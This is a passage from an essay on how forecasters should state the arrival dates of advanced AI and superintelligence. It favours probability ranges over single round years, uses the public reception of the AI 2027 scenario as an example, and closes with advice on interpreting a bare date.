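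The essay supports numerical forecasts in general and limits its argument to existential risk. But superintelligence dates share one of the weaknesses it identifies, since no tested model produces them. The objection is a good reason to ask for assumptions and resilience along with the numbers, but a weaker reason to go back to "by 2035", which is no better justified and is harder to prove wrong.

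Mellers and colleagues describe a common defense of coarse scales, that forecasters should be only as precise as they can justify. The imaginary forecaster can follow this principle by giving her later dates in five-year steps while still including her 10% and 90% years.

#### Effort

Naming five years and then checking them takes longer than naming one. Lewis accepts that this is often a waste of time. Someone going into town, for example, should say they will be back in a quarter of an hour or so, rather than in 13 minutes with an expected revision of 3 minutes.

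The level of detail should depend on how much the listener has at stake. In conversation, two points on the probability curve may be enough, and Adamczewski recommends giving two in short summaries of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A government planning for advanced AI, or a company deciding whether to build a data center, has good reason to ask for the whole curve.

#### Audiences hear only one date

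The scenario *AI 2027* shows how easily a forecast's other dates get left out. Its title gives Kokotajlo's most likely year but omits the authors' later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, meaning about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

Many people understood the AI 2027 forecast as a single deadline. After Kokotajlo gave a later date, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the revision as a failure of the prediction. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post correcting common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

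Forecasters can't control headlines, but they can avoid giving a single year. The shortest summary Adamczewski recommends is that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A journalist who shortens that sentence may still keep at least part of the range. The imaginary forecaster could say, "about one chance in five by 2035, and about one in five that it doesn't happen this century".

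Planners often need the probability of an early arrival more than the median. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or if it depends on superintelligence arriving then. A planner given only a median of 2046 cannot apply either test, because the median does not show how likely 2027 is.

### How to read a bare round date

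Most forecasters will go on saying "2035" or "in twenty years" without any of this detail. A reader can still recover some of it:

- **Check the event and who chose the year.** Dates for different levels of AI can be decades apart, and in a survey the researchers may have chosen the year.
- **Convert intervals from the date of the statement.** "In ten years", said in 2024, means 2034, even if an article repeats it in 2026.
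- **Don't assume a 50% chance.** The year could be a median, a most likely year, a deadline or the earliest plausible date. What the same person has said about earlier and later years may show which.
- **Allow for rounding, then for uncertainty.** Rounding may have moved a distant date by a few years, but the forecaster's actual uncertainty is usually much wider.
- **Look for conditions.** The AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

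If the reader can find none of this, they know only that the speaker considers the event plausible around that time. It would be a mistake to supply a probability for the speaker, or to give the date the same weight as a forecast that includes one.
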